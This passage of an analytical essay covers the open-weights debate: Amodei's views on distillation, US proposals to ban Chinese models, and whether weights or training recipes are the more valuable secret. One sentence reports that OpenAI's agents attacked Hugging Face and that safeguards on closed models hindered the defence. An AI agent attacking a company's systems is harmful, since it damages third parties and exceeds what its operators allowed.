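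His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build a stronger model than the United States has, and he says whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that concern. He wants to restrict chip sales, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier but not to the frontier itself.

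This view of distillation implies another reason to withhold weights, though Amodei doesn't give it in the post. If rivals gain that much from Claude's text, they would probably gain more from its weights, and Anthropic couldn't cut off their access once the weights were public.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold its weights, since it sells access to its models and other hosts could undercut it. Amodei denies wanting a ban on open weights to protect that business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI depend on closed models as well, but both signed the industry letter against restrictions, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out, though signing doesn't oblige them to publish anything.

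In an internal speech reported by Futu, Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued that closed models have a real business model and that only a company that makes money can gather enough computing power and talent. He also thought closed models would be cheaper to run than open models of the same ability. Baidu nevertheless published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in 2025. Li and Liang agree that a developer can run its own model more cheaply than outsiders can, but Liang concludes that the developer can therefore afford to give the weights away.

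### What governments want to control

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting open weights for the time being. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The agency considered marginal risk, meaning the danger open weights add beyond that of closed models and other tools. This approach works well for questions about how models are used, but it's harder to apply to a rival's next model because nobody has measured how much a release contributes to one.

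By 2026 the American debate was mostly about Chinese weights entering the United States. In late July, within days of Kimi K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, RedMonk reports. The White House also considered adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to GZERO Media. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, responded with a letter opposing restrictions. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, and RedMonk counted 235 by the end of the week.

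The letter said a ban would weaken competition and leave a few providers in control of critical technology. It also argued that broad access to capable models helps defenders. Amodei disagreed, especially about biology, where an attacker might need far less time than the people developing a vaccine. RedMonk gives a cybersecurity example that supports the letter. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, safeguards on closed models prevented Hugging Face from using them to defend itself, so it used a GLM model instead.

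A ban on using Chinese models would do little to slow their developers, who would keep their staff, data and chips. American companies would lose the most. Under such a ban, Cursor couldn't have built Composer 2 on Kimi, and Nvidia couldn't have used R1's solutions to train Llama-Nemotron. American companies could still read the Chinese papers, which describe the designs and methods most useful for building a successor.

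Reuters reported in July that Washington had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with China. In November, The Business Times described pressure on Chinese developers from limits on chips and distillation, which are closer to what Amodei had asked for than blacklisting is.

Chinese President Xi Jinping argued in July that open-weight AI is a fairer alternative to closed American models, according to GZERO Media, and China's state AI investment fund is one of DeepSeek's backers. As foreign companies build on Chinese models, China may gain influence over their technology. If Beijing limited overseas access, foreign firms could no longer get new models to run, adapt or learn from, but they would keep the models and papers they had already downloaded.

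### Are weights or training methods the more valuable secret?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, argues that developers should guard weights because they combine the results of heavy spending on computing, data and research. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for any of that work.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner considered training methods more urgent to protect than weights. He thought leading American labs were developing the key ideas for much stronger AI and protecting them poorly. A country that obtained those ideas could use them with its own chips to build later models, even without a copy of the current one.

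If Moonshot had kept K2 private, a thief who took its weights could have run it immediately and skipped both the research and a pretraining run costing roughly $4 million to $17 million. A thief who took only the recipe would still have had to pay for the run and wait for it to finish, but could also have used the recipe to improve later models. Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing as K2 did. If a competitor with K2-level methods could copy all of that improvement, it could do with 10²⁵ operations what would otherwise take 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the saving would grow with its budget.

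| What someone wants to do | With the weights alone | With the recipe alone |
|---|---|---|
| Run today's model, for good or ill | possible at once, with enough hardware | requires a full training run first |
| Sell or adapt today's model | possible at once | requires a full training run first |
| Train small or specialised models | useful as a teacher or starting point | useful if the methods work at a small size |
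| Train a stronger model from scratch | some help with design, data preparation and post-training | much more help, with enough computing and skilled staff |

Protecting weights, which is RAND's priority, therefore suits someone worried about a stolen model, but someone worried about a competitor's next model has more reason to protect recipes, as Aschenbrenner argues. Companies that publish their weights have already given them up, so their advantage in building the next model depends mainly on their recipes, staff and computing power.

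The distinction between weights and recipes could disappear if models become good enough to do AI research. Aschenbrenner himself feared the theft of such a model's weights, because the thief could use many copies of it to develop better training methods. Liang told investors that DeepSeek builds its models mainly to help its own researchers develop the next version, and that the models are already useful for this, though only alongside people. If a later version could find good training methods by itself, publishing its weights would also give rivals a way to produce their own recipes.
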